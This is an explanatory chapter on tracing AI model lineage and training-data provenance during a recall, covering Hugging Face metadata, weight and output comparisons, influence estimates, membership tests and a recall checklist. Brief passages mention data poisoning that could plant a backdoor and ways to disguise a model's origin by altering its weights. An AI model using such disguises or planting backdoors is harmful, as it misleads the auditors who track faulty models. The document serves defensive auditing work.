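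In 2025, a similar discovery led to a search by hand. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that had been available for download since 2019. The centre searched the academic literature for users and found more than 250 works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it reviewed more closely, 13 used the dataset and 29 relied on the NudeNet classifier or model. Many of those 29 would have been missed by a search for people who had downloaded the images. Searching academic papers also misses companies that publish nothing.

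### What Hugging Face records about parents

The easiest place to look for a model's relatives is the metadata its uploader supplied. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records for all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on February 3, 2026. They looked for a parent in each model's tags, then in several other fields, and found a usable link for 750,495 models, or 29%. The other 71% include models that developers trained from scratch, so a blank field can mean either that a model has no parent or that its uploader didn't declare one. The metadata therefore can't show how many parents are missing.

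*modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parentage, and describes the lineage record as almost entirely "on the honor system". The estimate comes from work on the Model Atlas, a proposed map of public models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) explains that a path through such a map would show which model descends from which. If each link also recorded the training data used at that step, an auditor could collect all the data a model had inherited.

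Missing links can cut off whole branches. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, trace 146 models back to IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model has 18 children, but only two of these have children of their own. If the developers of those two had not named their parent, a search from IBM's model would have found only the other 16 children. After removing faulty links, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models in 29,362 separate groups, the largest containing 44% of the models. Some of the smaller groups may be separate only because a developer didn't name the parent model.

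Small gaps in parent records compound over generations. If uploaders declare 80% of parents, each independently of the others, a search forward from a recalled model would find 80% of its children but only 51% of its great-grandchildren (0.8³).

Documentation also tends to get worse further from the base model. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, and that fine-tuned models' cards tended to be shorter than their parents' and to contain more automatically generated text. The family trees in the study include only declared relationships between weights. Two sizes of the same Qwen release count as unrelated because neither started from the other's weights, even though a recall of training data might affect both.

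A declared parent can also be wrong. The lineage field for ZXC172's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists version 1.4 as its base, but Hugging Face's card lists version 1.2 as the starting point. For prominent models, an investigator can check such claims against the developer's technical reports. *Model Maps* (2026) describes doing this by hand for 15 model families, but manual checking would not be feasible for two million models.

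Software can recover some missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. They trained classifiers on each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The setting names are useful because people who adapt a model often remove general settings, such as `temperature`, and add specialised ones, such as quantization options. The classifiers predict the licence, the method of reuse (such as fine-tuning or merging), the task, the model type and the training library. They were right about the model type 97.7% of the time and the task 91.3% of the time.

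Ajibode and colleagues then filled in missing licences and reuse methods for 167,089 models. The number of chains with a known method at every step more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% increase reported in the abstract is actually the new chains' share of the final total. The share of licence patterns containing a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

These results are less useful for a recall than they look. The classifiers describe how a child model came from its parent when the link between them is already known, but they do not recover a missing parent. They also always give an answer, even when the evidence is weak, so some of the new chains will contain errors.

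A configuration file sometimes holds a more direct clue. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's configuration file with the entry `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`, which appears to name the model the chatbot came from. Their classifiers miss this clue because they use only the names of settings, not the values. An uploader can edit the entry, so an investigator should check it against the weights.

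### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little. Suppose three of a parent's weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10). A fine-tuned child might have (0.51, −0.19, 0.10), at a distance of 0.014 from the parent, while an unrelated model with (−0.30, 0.40, 0.05) is about 1.0 away. Two models with billions of weights, trained separately from random starting values, are very unlikely to end up as close as this parent and child.

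A small distance shows that two models are related, but it is the same in both directions, so it doesn't identify the parent. A recall requires knowing the direction because faults pass from parent to child but not back. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduces MoTHer, a method that uses distance to decide which models to connect and kurtosis to choose the direction. Kurtosis measures how common extreme values are among the weights, and it tends to shift as training continues. An algorithm then finds the best tree overall. The paper uses MoTHer to reconstruct a graph of more than 500 models.

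Merged models need a different calculation because they have several parents. The insurer's base checkpoint is 60% chat model C and 40% document model D. If its developer had published no record of this, an investigator with copies of C and D could work out the proportions. For a weight that is 0.5 in C, 0.1 in D and 0.34 in the base checkpoint,

*α* = (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.6.

A single weight can't show that a model was merged, because the formula gives some value of *α* for almost any three numbers. If thousands of weights all give an *α* of 0.6, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The calculation gets harder if the developer used different proportions in different layers or fine-tuned the model after merging it.

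Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can alter its weights without changing its behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies a number by 3 and then by 4 gives the same result as one that multiplies it by 6 and then by 2, but their weights differ. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) lists this as a weakness of simple weight comparisons, and notes that a watermark helps only if the developer inserted it before release. The paper's method starts from a structure that many language models share, removes the part common to independently trained models, and compares what is left. The score is the same whichever model came first, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell parent from child.

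Even a good method can wrongly suggest that a developer copied another model. modelDNA's developers consider this error worse than missing a real relationship, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. It also prints typical scores for unrelated models beside each result. If it can't measure one of its signals, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so a missing measurement never counts as evidence of descent.

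In September 2024, the developer of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tuned model. According to modelDNA's developers, other people settled a public dispute over the model by comparing its weights with those of known models, which showed that the claims about it were false. This was possible because the developer had published the weights. When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders have to rely on the model's replies and whatever the company discloses. For example, B3IT detected the change to Together AI's Mistral model, but only the company's changelog identified the replacement.

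### Comparing outputs and probabilities

Without access to the weights, an investigator can compare what two models predict. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods for doing this. One, Model Provenance Testing, measures how often two models predict the same next token and compares this with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. Suppose the suspected child agrees with the candidate parent on 71% of prompts, while unrelated models agree with it on 48% to 56%. Descent is then a good explanation, but a model trained on the candidate's answers might score as high without inheriting any weights.

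PhyloLM builds a family tree of models from differences in their outputs, much as biologists build one from differences in DNA. It places every model at the end of a branch, so it shows which models are similar but not whether one is another's ancestor.

Ogawa and colleagues' own method, TRACE-Edge, finds the direction of descent without using the weights, but it requires log probabilities for text the investigator chooses. Fine-tuning a model on examples raises the probabilities it assigns to their answers, and its children inherit much of that increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent mainly on the one task it has learned since.

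For each task *τ*, such as translation, the method calculates

δ_τ(*f* → *m*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*S*(*m*, *x*, *y*) − *S*(*f*, *x*, *y*)].

Here *f* is the possible parent and *m* the possible child. *S* is the average log probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the sum covers *N* examples of the task. The method then scores each possible link:

*s*(*f* → *m*) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

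δ₁ is the largest change on any task, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest. The score is high when one task improves a lot and the others stay the same.

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes root model R on mathematics to make G, then fine-tunes G on translation to make H. Their average log probabilities are:

| Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| R | −2.0 | −1.8 |
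| G | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| H | −1.3 | −1.0 |

From G to H, mathematics changes by −0.1 and translation by +0.8, which gives a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. From R to H, both tasks improve, by 0.7 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Treating H as the parent of G gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The method calculates these scores for every pair and selects the tree with the highest total, which here is R to G to H.

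Ogawa and colleagues tested it on 25 small trees built from three base models and seven tasks. Twenty had seven models and five had nine.

| Method | Correct parents, using the training examples | Correct parents, using similar unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| TRACE-Set, a related method | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Comparison of outputs alone | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

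In a seven-model tree, choosing a parent at random would be right about 17% of the time. Always naming the root is a fairer baseline because it also requires no measurement. TRACE-Edge clearly beats that baseline on average. With unseen examples, its lead over comparing outputs is small, and on trees descended from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it found only 23.3% of parents, fewer than always naming the root.

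The main test assumed that the investigator knows which model is the root. When the method had to estimate the root, its accuracy using training examples fell only slightly, to 71.0%. The investigator must also know every task that any of the models learned and have every model in the tree, with no missing generations. None of the models can be a merge, which excludes the insurer's base checkpoint. These conditions may hold when a company checks work it has commissioned from a contractor, but they rarely hold on a public hub.

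Weights remain much better evidence when they are available. On all 25 trees, linking the models with the closest weights recovered every parent–child pair, but not which model was the parent.

### Tracing an output to training data

Suppose the insurer's assistant outputs a made-up rule about flood cover. Knowing the model's parents narrows the search to certain datasets, but the staff may want to find the document that led to the error. They could search the training data for matching text, estimate each training example's influence on the output, or test whether the model was trained on a particular document.

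Text matching requires access to the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in the models' training data that contain the same runs of words. A long, unusual match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the reply, because the model might have produced the same sentence from many similar ones. Finding no match doesn't rule out the data's influence either, since a model can repeat a false rule in new words. Few developers publish enough data for such a search. LAION notes that Llama, Mistral and Gemma have open weights but undisclosed training data.

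Influence estimates address the question of cause more directly. The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the reply became less likely, but nobody can afford to repeat that for millions of documents. An approximation uses the corrections made during training. If a step adjusts the weights by −*η g*(example), the loss on the reply, which is lower when the reply is more probable, changes by about

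−*η* × *g*(reply) · *g*(example),

where *g* is the direction in which each text's loss rises fastest and *η* is the step size. Suppose a model has two weights, *η* is 0.01 and the reply's direction is (2, 1). An example with direction (1, 1) has a product of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and lowers the loss by about 0.03, making the reply more likely. An example with direction (1, −2) has a product of zero and makes almost no difference. Adding up such effects over many saved checkpoints gives a ranking of the training examples.

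The ranking requires the data, the weights and preferably the checkpoints, so usually only the developer can produce it. It is approximate, because an early example can affect how the model responds to every later one. The developer can test the ranking by removing the top few hundred examples and repeating a short stage of training.

Membership tests require less access. The investigator measures the probability the model assigns to the suspect documents and compares it with the probability for similar documents that can't have been in its training data. One document is rarely enough, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Ogawa and colleagues describe a 2024 method called LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several of these signals across a whole collection, such as a book, and applies a statistical test.

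Comparing many documents makes a small training effect detectable. Suppose training on a document raises its average log probability per token by 0.05, while this average varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 suspect documents and 100 unseen ones, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/100), or 0.071, which is larger than the effect. With 4,000 of each, it is 0.011, and the effect is about 4.5 standard errors. But the two sets must be alike. If the unseen documents are newer, the model may assign them lower probabilities because they mention recent events, which would produce a false positive for membership.

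TRACE-Edge's results show why an investigator should test with the exact suspect documents. Ogawa and colleagues checked whether models still showed the effect of tasks that their ancestors had learned. They detected it in 22 of 24 cases using the original training examples, but in only 11 of 24, no better than chance, using similar examples from the same source. A fine-tuned model can therefore carry a detectable trace of its parent's training data, but the trace is specific to the examples used in training. These models had trained on each example five times. A document that a base model trained on once, among billions, would leave a much fainter trace.

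### A recall checklist

Suppose someone finds poisoned examples in the support conversations used to train chat model C, and the insurer has no record of what went into its base checkpoint. The staff should start with the strongest evidence they can get and work down this list:

| Evidence | What to do | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed record | Search attestations for the hash of the recalled dataset or model | The signer may have left out an input, or an intruder may have controlled the signing system |
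| 2. Matching file hash | Search storage and public hubs for exact copies | Misses copies that someone has quantized, converted or fine-tuned |
| 3. Unsigned declaration | Read AIBOMs, model cards, configuration files and papers, and follow the links | The uploader may have omitted the parent or named the wrong one |
| 4. Similar weights | Compare the model with the recalled one and with unrelated models | Can miss disguised weights, and may not show which model is the parent |
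| 5. High probability for the recalled examples | Compare them with similar examples the model can't have seen | Misses faint traces, and gives false alarms if the two sets differ |
| 6. Similar outputs | Compare the model's predictions with those of the recalled model and unrelated ones | Can't distinguish descent from imitation or shared training data |

The staff should sort their models into affected, cleared and unresolved. A declared link or a close match between weights is enough to treat a model as affected while they investigate. Clearing a model takes stronger evidence, because a negative result from any of the last five rows may only mean that the method missed a connection. Only a complete and trustworthy record of the model's inputs can rule out a connection. Without one, the base checkpoint stays unresolved even if every test comes back negative.

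The response to an unresolved model should depend on the possible harm. If the poisoned conversations contain a few wrong labels, the insurer can keep the model and test it on questions those labels might affect. If the conversations could have planted a backdoor, the insurer should replace the checkpoint, because ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor.

Before the staff delete the old files, they should find every program that loads them and, if the law allows it, keep an isolated copy for investigators. They should also send the recalled hashes to anyone who received a model from the insurer, since those recipients may have made further copies that the insurer can't see.
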